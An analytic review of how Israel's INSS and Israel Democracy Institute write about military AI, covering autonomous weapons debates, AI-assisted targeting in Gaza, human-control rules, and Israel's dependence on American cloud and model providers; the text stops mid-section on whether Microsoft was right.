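# Military AI in the Work of Israel's INSS and the Israel Democracy Institute

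## Who are the two institutes, and what military AI are they writing about?

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv and the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI) in Jerusalem are Israeli policy research institutes. Researchers at both write about how Israel should build artificial intelligence for defence and what limits the military should accept in using it. IDI studies Israel's democratic institutions, and mostly comes to military AI through its work on privacy law, technology regulation and the state's dependence on foreign cloud companies. Neither institute has any authority over the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The US National Defense University has an unrelated institute, also called INSS, that publishes on AI and war too.

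### The institutes and their money

INSS dates from 2006, when it took in the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies at Tel Aviv University, and it is still linked to the university. INSS's *Vision and Mission* traces the idea for the institute to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which caught Israel by surprise. Some people in and around the university thought this happened partly because nobody outside the establishment had the job of checking the assumptions behind government and military plans.

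INSS is less of an outsider today than that history suggests. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives its mission as safeguarding Israel's future as the democratic nation-state of the Jewish people, strengthening it as a regional power and keeping it among the liberal democracies. Most of the budget comes from gifts by individuals, companies and foundations, which INSS says keep it independent. Members of its Partners' Forum pay at least $10,000 a year and get regular security briefings.

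Private money may spare INSS from depending on a ministry's budget, but the institute has close ties to the military, and its senior people move in and out of the organisation they assess. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, INSS's executive director, the retired major general Tamir Hayman, led the defence minister's advisory team, and the institute set up nine task forces to write for the team, according to INSS's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). In June 2025, the IDF's chief of staff called on Hayman to be "Shadow Commander of IDF Intelligence" during the twelve-day campaign against Iran.

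INSS writes for officials, business and media leaders, foreign diplomats and organisations, and the general public. The 2024 report also lists unpublished recommendations for the Prime Minister's Office, the National Security Council, the IDF and the intelligence services, so the published papers on AI are only part of what INSS tells the government. Most of these papers come from a programme called Advanced Technologies and National Security.

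IDI opened in 1991 and works through five research centres (Israel Democracy Institute, 2026). It aims to strengthen Israel's democratic values and institutions, improve government and build solidarity among the country's communities. IDI's *Annual Report* for 2025 lists a budget of $13.4 million, which had not yet been audited, and 96% of it came from grants. American foundations dominate the donor list. The list also includes two Israeli ministries, Energy and Environmental Protection, as partners, but not the Ministry of Defense.

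IDI aims much of its work at legislators and the press. In 2025 its staff appeared before Knesset committees 163 times and published 148 opinion pieces and columns in Israeli print media. Its AI work belongs mainly to the Democracy in the Digital Age Program, whose 2025 projects were civilian and dealt with AI in the workplace, disinformation, and the protection of children, older people and minorities. A separate Center for Security and Democracy covers the military and emergency powers and accounts for about 5% of the institute's spending.

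The Israel Democracy Institute's *Democracy in the Digital Age Program* covers the military when it uses shared infrastructure. One article on the programme's page is about Microsoft ending some cloud services to Unit 8200, the IDF's signals intelligence unit. Another argues that Israel's sovereignty depends on Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Both are concerned with digital sovereignty, a state's control over its own data, computing infrastructure, core technologies and the rules that govern them.

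INSS and IDI have ties to each other and are not opposed camps, one for the generals and one for civil liberties. Dorit Beinisch, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, sits on INSS's board and on IDI's international advisory board. The Diane and Guilford Glazer Foundation supports IDI, and INSS's centre for Israel–China policy carries the Glazer name.

### The authors

Liran Antebi wrote much of INSS's earlier work on autonomous weapons and AI, including a 2020 memorandum on national AI policy. Her doctorate at Tel Aviv University was about military robots and how democracies use force. TPS's *Liran Antebi* (2017), a short biography from an Israeli news agency, gives her rank as major in the Israeli Air Force and mentions reserve service. She has advised the Defense Ministry and was a member of iPRAW, an international panel of experts on regulating autonomous weapons. States have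 discussed that subject since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

Antebi no longer runs the INSS programme. Tel Aviv University's *Researchers* page lists her as a senior visiting researcher at its Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, and as a former director at INSS. It also says she consults for the Ministry of Economy and advises technology start-ups. Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*, a conference report from September 2025, names her as vice president of strategy at Shifters AI. She wrote her 2020 memorandum and her main 2023 study while at INSS, but she made her recent public remarks while also working in the AI business.

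Hadas Lorber heads the technology programme at INSS. She has more than 25 years of experience in national security, intelligence and international relations, according to INSS's *Hadas Lorber* page. Before joining INSS, she headed the foreign policy division of the National Security Council, where she promoted a dialogue with the United States on emerging technologies and helped shape Israel's AI policy "in alignment with U.S. government priorities". She therefore comments on a policy she helped make. She also heads an institute for responsible AI at the Holon Institute of Technology and lectures at Reichman University.

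Lorber's 2026 papers cover chips, computing power, the Pentagon's AI doctrine and the risk that Washington will cut foreigners off from American models. She says Israel needs "access sovereignty", meaning reliable, continuous access to the most advanced AI models. This is a more modest aim than digital sovereignty, because a state can have access to a model it neither owns nor controls.

IDI's main author on military AI is Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a lawyer who heads its digital programme. Her institute profile, *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, lists a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University and postdoctoral study at Harvard. In 2018 and 2019 she led a team from government, industry, academia and civil society that drafted a new privacy law. Her book *Humans, Machines and the State* (2023) is about regulating AI in Israel. She also oversees the ethics tribunal of the journalists' association,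 sits on the state's Supreme Council of Archives and writes monthly for TheMarker's business magazine. Her background is in civil law and the media, and she often asks the military questions she first asked police forces and technology companies.

### Weapons that select targets, and software that recommends them

This literature discusses two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. It is meant to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each use of force. The difference matters legally because a treaty that covered only autonomous weapons, defined this way, would not apply to decision-support software, however much of the work the software did.

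The two best-known Israeli examples are decision-support systems. Dolinko and Antebi (2023), in *Embracing the Organized Mess*, describe "The Gospel" as an IDF program that generates target recommendations, and list it beside "The Alchemist", which detects targets visually in real time. As evidence of The Gospel's value, they cite Operation Guardian of the Walls, the fighting with Hamas in Gaza in May 2021. The IDF produced 200 high-quality targets in twelve days, a number that had previously taken almost a year, and the air force attacked half of them.

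That is roughly a thirtyfold increase in speed, a measure of output that Antebi was still citing at the 2025 conference. Unless they have many more colleagues, analysts who have to check thirty times as many targets a day spend less time on each one. Dolinko and Antebi also write that AI has reduced collateral damage, but they give no figures for civilian harm with and without the software, so that claim has much weaker support than the one about speed.

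The IDF's Lavender system became public in April 2024, during the Gaza war, when the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. He reported that Lavender marked people, whereas the Gospel marked buildings. According to the officers, Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said human review took about 20 seconds per target.

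The IDF replied that such systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and who make the decision. In both accounts a person approves the strike, but the accounts differ over how much that person checked. The label "decision support" doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it describes only who gives the approval.

Some Israeli projects are closer to the line between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. Dolinko and Antebi mention Rafael's SmartTrigger, which automates the steps between identifying a target and assigning it to a weapon. A person can still give final approval in such a process, even when software does nearly everything before that. Another project, "Standoff In", would send armed uncrewed vehicles ahead of the troops, with soldiers controlling them from a safe distance. Israel also leads the world in loitering weapons, which wait in the air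 over an area before striking. Whether one counts as autonomous depends on whether an operator has to confirm the target.

### The "organized mess"

*Embracing the Organized Mess* is the fullest account from INSS authors of who builds Israel's military AI. Inbar Dolinko, one of its authors, had coordinated the INSS programme on AI and worked at the Defense Ministry. The study was published by the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, and the observatory is part of a project funded by the German military's research centre. Its authors knew the Israeli system from the inside, but they had to draw much of their evidence from the Israeli press because the relevant budgets are classified.

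The IDF writes much of its own software. Unit 8200 developed the targeting programs, and Unit 9900 applies AI to visual intelligence. The Computer and IT Directorate's AI division, which was new when Dolinko and Antebi wrote, built a system to warn soldiers near Gaza of anti-tank missiles. One laboratory does non-combat work, using machine learning to predict which soldiers will extend their service and to design training that prevents injuries.

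MAFAT, the Defense Ministry's research and development directorate, links the military to universities and companies. It runs open prize competitions in data science and may invite the winners to work on its own projects. It also set up a programme with two civilian bodies for Hebrew and Arabic language processing, because Israeli intelligence needs both languages and commercial progress in them had lagged behind English. The large defence firms build the hardware. ELTA, a subsidiary of Israel Aerospace Industries, is developing CARMEL, an armoured vehicle that a crew of two could operate.

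Conscription largely holds these parts together. The technology units select talented school-leavers by examination, train them for two to six months and put them to work. Many later join or found companies, and return as reservists who know both the military's problems and the industry's latest tools. About a hundred graduates of Unit 81, a technology unit in military intelligence, set up some fifty companies between 2003 and 2010. It also helps that distances are short and people know each other. Dolinko and Antebi add that a sense of "partnership of fate" makes engineers willing to help.

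They conclude that this arrangement worked because it was informal, which let Israel respond quickly to new threats without waiting for a plan. But in May 2023 no single body was responsible for defence AI, and it had no national strategy or proper budget. A government committee with more than 300 experts had proposed spending NIS 1–2 billion a year for five years. The government never officially endorsed the proposal, as Israel held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022 and went three years without a state budget. A second committee asked for NIS 1 billion in total over the five years, including NIS 550 million for urgent projects.

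A bigger budget would not fix some of the weaknesses they describe. Secrecy stops defence bodies from sharing data, sometimes even within one organisation. Private firms draw skilled people away by offering better conditions. Most of the data comes from routine periods or past emergencies, so a model can be trained for the previous war. Dolinko and Antebi made that point roughly five months before the October 2023 attack.

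They conclude that Israel should replace its disorganized approach with a national plan, central oversight and a dedicated budget. The case is reasonable but weaker than they make it sound. By their own account, Israel's successes came without central management, and the country still ranked fifth in the 2023 Global AI Index. They infer decline from falling rankings and blame it on a lack of strategy and money, but they also cite Israel's small size, which a central body can't change. Such a body might fix the duplication and the problems with data-sharing, but it might also slow the informal exchange that they credit for the results.

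Israel has since filled part of the institutional gap. In 2023 the Defense Ministry's director general, Eyal Zamir, announced a dedicated organisation for AI and robotics within MAFAT. The ministry launched an AI and Autonomy Administration there in January 2025, two months before Zamir became the IDF's chief of staff. The government has since added a national AI directorate. Dolinko and Antebi also asked for military doctrine for AI and expert attention to its legal and ethical problems, which a new office does not supply by itself. When they wrote, neither the IDF nor the ministry had published a position on bias, on whether commanders must be able to understand an AI system's output, or on how AI changes the pace of war.

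## What limits do they propose on autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting?

Liran Antebi, INSS's main author on autonomous weapons, argued against an international ban and advised Israel to write its own rules. Her proposals are about autonomous weapons, so they do not cover decision-support systems such as the Gospel and Lavender. At IDI, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler has written about how the Israeli state should regulate AI and how public bodies should adopt new technology.

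### INSS and the case against a ban

INSS's work on the subject goes back at least to January 2014, when Gabi Siboni and Yoni Eshpar wrote *Dilemmas in the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. They expected weapons to become steadily more autonomous, and doubts about their moral and legal legitimacy to multiply as armies used them more. Some critics were already calling for sweeping restrictions on the technology. Siboni and Eshpar advised Israel, as a leader in building and using such weapons, on how to prepare for the public and legal challenges ahead. The weakness of this framing is that it need not lead to limits, because a country can prepare for criticism by getting better at justifying all of its weapons instead of giving some up.

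Antebi challenged the critics directly in INSS's *The UN and Autonomous Weapons Systems* in June 2015. Human Rights Watch had published a report on accountability to coincide with the CCW states' meeting in Geneva that April. It argued that the prospect of standing trial is supposed to deter soldiers, commanders and ministers from committing war crimes, but that putting a robot on trial would be meaningless, and prosecuting an engineer for deaths that happened years after the design work would make little sense. Human Rights Watch therefore wanted a total ban on developing and making these weapons, like the CCW's ban on blinding lasers.

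Antebi complained that the debate was one-sided. Human Rights Watch held five events on the days of the meeting, the UN committee's website listed them, and apparently nobody argued for the weapons. She argued that autonomous weapons would keep soldiers out of danger, especially when fighting guerrillas and terrorists, and might let the UN expand its own peacekeeping forces without borrowing national armies. She also argued that better sensors and faster computation could spare bystanders, and that a machine that did only what its programmers allowed might break the laws of war less often, provided they had built those laws into it.

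That last condition is demanding, because the laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and Antebi offered no evidence that a machine could do this. Her answer on accountability also has a problem. She pointed out that self-driving trucks raise the same question of liability, but by her own account US regulators had allowed those trucks on highways only with a human driver aboard, partly because nobody had settled who would be liable. Applying the same caution to weapons would keep a person in control of them, which is roughly what Human Rights Watch wanted.

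The 2015 article was aimed at the UN and made no explicit recommendation to Israel. Antebi wanted the UN to listen to others besides human rights groups and to discuss limits on AI in general. She thought uncontrolled AI could endanger far more people than armed robots would.

Antebi (2018) gave her advice to Israel three years later, in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems*. She first explained why a treaty was unlikely. Only 26 countries supported a pre-emptive ban, and most of them were neither technological leaders nor otherwise powerful. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel all opposed changing international law. States had not agreed on what "autonomous" meant. Because the same AI has civilian uses, a ban that covered only armies also might not work.

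Israel also had its own reasons to resist a ban. Iran and Lebanon had not signed the convention, so a ban could bind Israel but not these enemies. A broad treaty might outlaw weapons that Israel exports, such as the Harop and Harpy. These weapons, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, can loiter in the air, find a target by its radar signals and dive into it without human input. Antebi cited foreign reports that China, India, Germany, Turkey and Azerbaijan had bought Israeli loitering weapons. Azerbaijan reportedly killed seven people, whom Armenian officials called volunteers, with a Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh. Some observers consider them the first victims of a "killer robot", though outsiders do not know whether the weapon was operating autonomously.

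She recommended that Israel work with states with similar interests, such as the United States, Britain, India and South Korea, because its diplomatic position was too weak for it to act alone. If Washington and Moscow abandoned regulation, Israel might be able to do the same. Until then, she thought, Israel should follow the law and be as open as possible, which would also help obstruct those seeking limits that did not suit it.

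Antebi's most constructive suggestion was that Israel consider adopting its own official, public rules on what manufacturers may build and what commanders may do. Israel already had at least one practice of this kind. Operators of Iron Dome, its rocket-defence system, have to approve each interception, even though the system could work without them and fires at objects, not people.

Antebi wrote that Israel could keep the right to cancel the guidelines if international events obliged it to, and she presented this as an advantage. But other states would have little reason to rely on guidelines that Israel could drop whenever they became inconvenient, least of all in wartime. She replied that internal rules, though easier to cancel, had a better chance of changing how armies behave than a treaty that might never exist. That is a fair point, but it holds only if Israel publishes the rules.

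The American model she had in mind is also less strict than she described. She wrote that the Pentagon had told its units not to buy or use weapons without humans in the operating loop. The 2012 directive actually required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allowed senior officials to approve weapons that select targets themselves. Copying it would not guarantee that a person approved every Israeli strike.

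By 2019, in INSS's *The Proliferation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Antebi was predicting that the UN would find it hard to ban or limit autonomous weapons, and that they would become the main weapons used in combat within about two decades. She expected armies to want their advantages and nobody to be able to stop them. She thought the debate had concentrated too much on law and morality and had missed larger effects on politics, economies and civilian life. Her forecast gave Israel something to plan for, but it did not include a rule for Israel to follow. Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, because a government that expects a ban to fail has little reason to support one, and Israel is among the states whose refusal makes failure more likely.

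### Israel's position and the talks in Geneva

The government's view on treaties is close to Antebi's. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Israel said that existing law, in particular international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), is sufficient to govern any future use of lethal autonomous weapons. It added that such weapons could serve humanitarian as well as military aims, an argument Antebi had made in 2015. It called the CCW the most suitable forum and warned against initiatives elsewhere. The CCW works by consensus, so Israel has more influence there than in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can outvote it.

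The submission contains nothing like Antebi's proposal for public internal rules. It also states bluntly that international law does not require "human control" over weapons. In Israel's view, control is not an end in itself, though it may help an army meet its other legal duties.

This is compatible with what Israel (2019) had told the CCW's expert group, that human judgment "will always be an integral part" of any process involving these weapons, but only because Israel defines judgment broadly. Antebi reported that Israel's position in April 2018 was that developers take the laws of war into account when they design a weapon, and that the commander who deploys it is responsible for using it lawfully. On this view, a person can exercise judgment long before an attack, and the weapon can then choose its target without further human approval. Israel's assurance therefore guarantees much less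 human control than the Iron Dome rule does.

The drafts in Geneva have moved towards a stronger requirement. Campaigners had long asked for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the advocacy group Article 36 that was already losing support when Antebi wrote in 2018. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the text under discussion in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves. How much control each context requires is open to dispute, but the wording goes further than Israel's reading of the law.

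The CCW conference of November 2026 agreed to two more years of talks instead of turning that text into a treaty. The talks are meant to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year. About a hundred states demanded limits, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding agreement, according to Walla's *מי ישלוט ברובוטים הקטלניים?* ("Who will control the killer robots?"). Israel did not block the weaker outcome, though any single state could have done so.

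Antebi has therefore been right about the diplomacy so far. Her prediction about the weapons is harder to judge because it has more than a decade left to run. Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, but armies have not yet deployed them widely.

Even a binding treaty might not cover the AI that Israel is best known for using. Before the November conference, researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that the draft's description of an autonomous weapon would exclude decision-support systems such as those Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Some participants want to include these systems, but the SIPRI researchers warned that doing so could reopen the argument over definitions and force the talks to start over.

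### IDI's rules for public bodies

Shwartz Altshuler's approach to rules is domestic. Her December 2024 questionnaire, *אדם, מכונה, מדינה* (Shwartz Altshuler 2024), shares its title with her book *Humans, Machines and the State* and is presented as a guide for Israeli government authorities that are adopting new technologies. A questionnaire is meant to make officials think about a system before they depend on it. Its weakness is that the body that wants the technology also answers the questions.

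It is unclear whether the book or the questionnaire applies to the military. "Government authorities" could include the Defense Ministry, but the phrase doesn't specifically mention the ministry or the IDF. No public body has to follow a research institute's guide. A targeting unit could use the same method, but it would need questions that a welfare office doesn't, such as what error rate is acceptable when a mistake can kill a family and how long an officer must spend on each recommendation.

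IDI has gone further on police surveillance. After reports that officers had used NSO's spyware on Israeli citizens, IDI writers called for new privacy legislation and a "privacy czar" to oversee surveillance technology. They have also raised doubts about a bill to let the police use facial recognition. A law and an outside overseer would be a stronger check than a questionnaire, and both could in principle apply to military AI. Secrecy would make that difficult, because the overseer would need access to classified systems and could publish little about them.

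### What the institutes have published on the Gospel and Lavender

At INSS, Dolinko and Antebi treated the Gospel's output of targets as evidence of success but also noted gaps in the military's published policy. Their study appeared almost a year before Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, so they could not respond to its claims about errors and hasty reviews. INSS's four earlier texts deal with autonomous weapons and predate the controversy.

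The English list on the Israel Democracy Institute's *AI & Tech* page has no article about AI targeting. One op-ed on the list argues that the defence establishment must rethink its faith in technological superiority, because "infinite data points" and advanced tools had failed to produce a response, but it still favours investing in that superiority "with a clearer head". Another piece is about using ChatGPT for military intelligence and war simulation. Both are about whether technology helps Israel to understand its enemies, not how the army chooses whom to strike. IDI also publishes in Hebrew, and its security lawyers work outside the digital programme, so the English list is weak evidence that the institute has published nothing on AI targeting.

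### Do soldiers trust the software too much?

The IDF defends its targeting by saying that trained humans make the decisions, a position it repeated in September 2026, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. Many critics reply that the people who approve the strikes suffer from automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, which would make their approval a formality.

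Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech tested this on Israeli military personnel. For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic design, in which participants in simulated situations assessed intelligence from either an AI system or human analysts. If participants deferred to machines, they should have approved more strikes when the intelligence came from the AI.

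Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers had supplied the information than when an AI system had, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers call this algorithmic aversion. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the aversion shrank when the system gave reasons for its recommendations. Shereshevsky (2026) went further in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap. He reported no evidence of automation bias, but cautioned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

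The experiments are good evidence against the assumption that soldiers naturally defer to machines, an assumption Shereshevsky says legal scholars often repeat without testing. They are weaker evidence about what happened in Gaza, because someone with a long list of targets and only the 20 seconds for each that Abraham reported may approve a recommendation without trusting it. Taking part in a study is also different from working through the night under a commander who wants more targets.

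Participants approved fewer strikes when the advice came from software, but this doesn't show that they rejected the wrong targets and kept the right ones. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but a plausible explanation could also make a soldier more confident in a bad recommendation. A rule that only requires a person's approval, like the one for Iron Dome, doesn't specify how much time and information that person gets. For a system like Lavender, those details may matter more than the approval itself.

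### Many lawful strikes

Shereshevsky sees a deeper risk that would remain even if officers checked every target properly. He developed the argument with Yuval Shany, a Hebrew University law professor who has also been a fellow at IDI, but it is their own argument, not the institute's. International humanitarian law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to attack every one. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed.

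Software removes much of that last restraint. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that finds a hundred legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Dolinko and Antebi's figures for the fighting of May 2021 work out to about 17 a day. An army could cause far more destruction than before without breaking the law, and Shereshevsky thinks this is most likely where the two sides hate each other and want to hit as much as they can.

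He and Shany suggest tightening the rule of proportionality, which forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain. In strikes assisted by AI, the law could presume that civilian harm above a fixed threshold is illegal, or allow such harm only when the target is high-value. Either rule would limit targeting far more directly than Antebi's proposals, and would apply whether or not a person approved the strike. But states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target. Fixed thresholds could also reward an enemy for placing its fighters among civilians, as Shereshevsky acknowledges.

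Ben Daniel (2026) gives a harsher account in the +972 Magazine article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The article ties the destruction to what Israel's leaders said they wanted, whereas Shereshevsky and Shany's argument doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. If Ben Daniel is right about the leaders, stricter rules for the software would remove one of their means but wouldn't change their intention. Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without these systems would have destroyed much less or would have bombed as widely as its human analysts could manage.

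## How should Israel build AI for defence, and on whom can it depend?

Antebi worried about Israel falling behind in military AI as well as about the weapons themselves. In 2019 INSS convened a team of experts to develop a national policy, and she wrote the resulting memorandum, published in Hebrew in September 2020 and in English in February 2021. INSS's Hadas Lorber wants AI built into the army's command and planning. Both plans need computing power and advanced models that Israel gets largely from American companies. Since 2025, one of those companies and the US government have each shown that they can cut off access.

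### Antebi's national plan

In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, Antebi (2021) sorted the country's difficulties with AI into four groups. The technical ones include a shortage of data and servers, and the "black box" problem, that users can't see how an AI system reached its answer. Organisational difficulties come from small budgets, competition with private firms for staff, and senior officers' reluctance to act on a machine's analysis. Difficulties in use arise because systems can fail in conditions that their training didn't cover, or work faster than their operators can follow. Security and political difficulties include the arms race, cyberattacks, the law of war and job losses.

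Antebi's answer to the black box problem is fairly permissive. She wrote that if a machine is statistically less likely to err than a person, it is better to rely on the machine, unless the state has decided not to on moral or legal grounds. That is sensible where people can measure the errors, but measuring them is hard in war because, as she acknowledged, the available data may not resemble the next war.

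Antebi made about forty recommendations in seven areas: organisation, research and development, budgets and infrastructure, personnel, ethics and safety, knowledge sharing, and international relations. She recommended that Israel write a national AI strategy, set up a body to manage it and give the field its own continuing budget. Researchers should start by adding AI to products in which Israel is already strong, such as drones, and should develop Hebrew language processing. She singled out infrastructure and personnel as urgent. She did not estimate what her recommendations would cost, and largely left the new body to decide which fields a small country should give up.

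On safety, she wanted organisations to set standards and supervise the use of AI, and an ethical code for the defence establishment, especially for teams of people and machines. Until the technology had proved safe, researchers should favour tools that help people over tools that replace them. Israel should also "determine which systems will retain mechanisms of human supervision and control". Elsewhere in the memorandum she wrote that systems using lethal force need some human involvement, but she did not include this in her recommendations. A government could therefore follow them all and still decide that very few systems need human supervision.

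Her advice on infrastructure looks the most important in hindsight. Companies had overtaken the army in developing AI, but the security agencies could not use commercial computing services, partly because they handle classified information. She wanted the state to provide them with hardware and a cloud.

Antebi also warned about depending on AI itself. If most of the army's tools rely on AI, a power cut, a software fault or an attack could disable them all at once. She wanted Israel to keep weapons, vehicles and communications that work without AI. Keeping them costs money, and she accepted that enemies willing to take more risks would not have to spend it.

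### The Pentagon as a model

In *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, Lorber (2026) proposed a bigger change. The US Department of War used to add AI to one task at a time, but its "AI-first" doctrine treats AI as a basic part of command. The department has told the armed services to experiment faster with advanced models, and has opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform meant to bring AI tools to millions of service members and employees. Its leading projects include software for managing battles and for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. The main benefit it expects is that commanders will get from sensor data to a decision faster than the enemy.

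Lorber wants Israel to do the same in its chain of command, intelligence work and planning for wars on several fronts. She also recommends closer cooperation with the United States. She thinks Israel can help write international standards for responsible military AI, but doesn't say what those standards should require.

Lorber's evidence is the American campaign against Iran. According to the US press reports she relies on, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude to analyse intelligence, identify targets and run "what if" simulations. If the reports are right, the Pentagon has begun to put its doctrine into practice, but that doesn't show the doctrine worked. Lorber gives no figure for the time saved, no error rate and no comparison with strikes officers planned without the model. The Americans also had Tomahawk missiles and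 stealth aircraft, which would have given them a great advantage over Iran whatever software they used. This example isn't enough to support her conclusion that AI "changes the rules of the game".

The paper also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that gives Israel a reason to hesitate before copying the Americans. Anthropic refused to remove all the safeguards on its model, which would have let the military use it for any lawful purpose. The company argued that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of civilians was illegitimate. The Pentagon threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk". Lorber treats the dispute as a sign of wider tension between security and ethics, but it also matters to Israel for a practical reason. If the Israeli army built an American model into its chain of command, it could face the same limits,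 with far less power to bargain over them.

### "Technology will hold the line"

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's Defense Establishment Must Rethink its Conception of Technological Superiority*, written within weeks of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, warns against this kind of confidence. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israel's leaders assumed that the regular army could hold off an invasion until the reserves arrived. The article compares this assumption with a newer belief that "technology will hold the line", the technology being the fence, cameras and sensors around Gaza.

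On this account, the army had developed "techno-euphoria", a preference for technical solutions without proof that they work better. Fewer recruits wanted to serve in combat units, which further tempted the army to replace people with machines. The barrier forced Hamas to look for another way to attack, while Israel's pride in it made the army complacent.

Some of the failures were mundane. Snipers reportedly knocked out observation equipment, and nobody had replaced three observation balloons that came down in the weeks before the attack. Intelligence agencies had so much data that they mistook it for knowledge, but they lacked human analysis. Different branches had built similar tools for monitoring social media without knowing that others had done the same. The article recommends backup systems, stronger cyber defence, server farms in more than one place and "humans at the helm".

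All this is better evidence of neglect than of a fault in AI. Spare cameras are also technology, and the article concedes that the disaster might have happened anyway. Outside IDI, analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) also argued that a sense of technological superiority had clouded the IDF's vision, and an essay in American Affairs discusses what critics call the IDF's "cult of technology".

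Lorber expects AI to help commanders cope with an overload of information, but her paper on the Pentagon doesn't mention the 2023 attack, the obvious test of her proposal. According to the IDI article, Israeli intelligence already had machine analysis and still misread what it saw. Israel could build AI into its command system while keeping backups and more human analysts. That would also suit Antebi, but Israel would have to pay for all three.

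### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the IDF's Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, the storage began in 2022, and by July 2025 servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The unit had reportedly turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not hold an entire population's calls, the kind of shortage that Antebi had wanted the state to fix.

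An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no breach of Microsoft's terms. The company now hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which examined Microsoft's business records but not the Israeli files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. It had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company still supplies the Defense Ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

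Shwartz Altshuler, in *Microsoft’s kill switch threatens Israel’s national security*, saw this as the first of four widening circles of exposure:

- **Intelligence:** the analysis of intercepted communications, where Microsoft had just cut Unit 8200 off.
- **Operations:** command dashboards, maps, encrypted communications and training simulators that run on commercial clouds.
- **Nimbus:** the government's cloud project, which has data centres in Israel but uses Google's and Amazon's technology.
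- **The home front:** airport facial recognition, biometric border control and the app that warns civilians of attacks.

She concluded that local servers are not enough without local control.

A company has cut Israel off in only the first of the four circles, and the damage there seems to have been limited. Military officials told Israeli media that Unit 8200 had backed up its data and lost no operational capability, though they had an obvious reason to play down any loss. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* estimated that a move to another provider could take months, and mentioned Oracle, whose leaders openly support Israel, as a supplier less vulnerable to political pressure.

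The outer circles rest on the assumption that a company willing to cut off services used for mass surveillance might also cut off those used for rocket warnings. Microsoft enforced a specific rule against the mass surveillance of civilians and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. An air-raid app seems unlikely to break any rule. The risk in the second circle is more plausible, because a company could decide that software used to choose targets violates its policies.

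Nimbus may be better protected than Shwartz Altshuler thought. In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported on leaked documents about the contract. According to an extract at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel violates their terms of service. The Wire, which republished the +972 version, adds that the companies would face heavy financial penalties for a breach. These terms are close to the "ironclad contractual guarantees" that Shwartz Altshuler wanted Israel to demand.

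Google's public account differs from the leaked terms. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a Google spokesperson said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow the company's acceptable use policy. EFF, an American digital rights group, complains that Google has declined to resolve the contradiction. Even if the leaked terms are accurate, a contract can only make it expensive for a company to cut Israel off, and it may not help if the US government orders the company to do so.

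### Was Microsoft right?

Shwartz Altshuler described the programme as a counterterror initiative and left the ethics of the surveillance for "a different article". That is a large omission, because a supplier's power to stop a programme can be a danger or a safeguard, depending on what the programme does.

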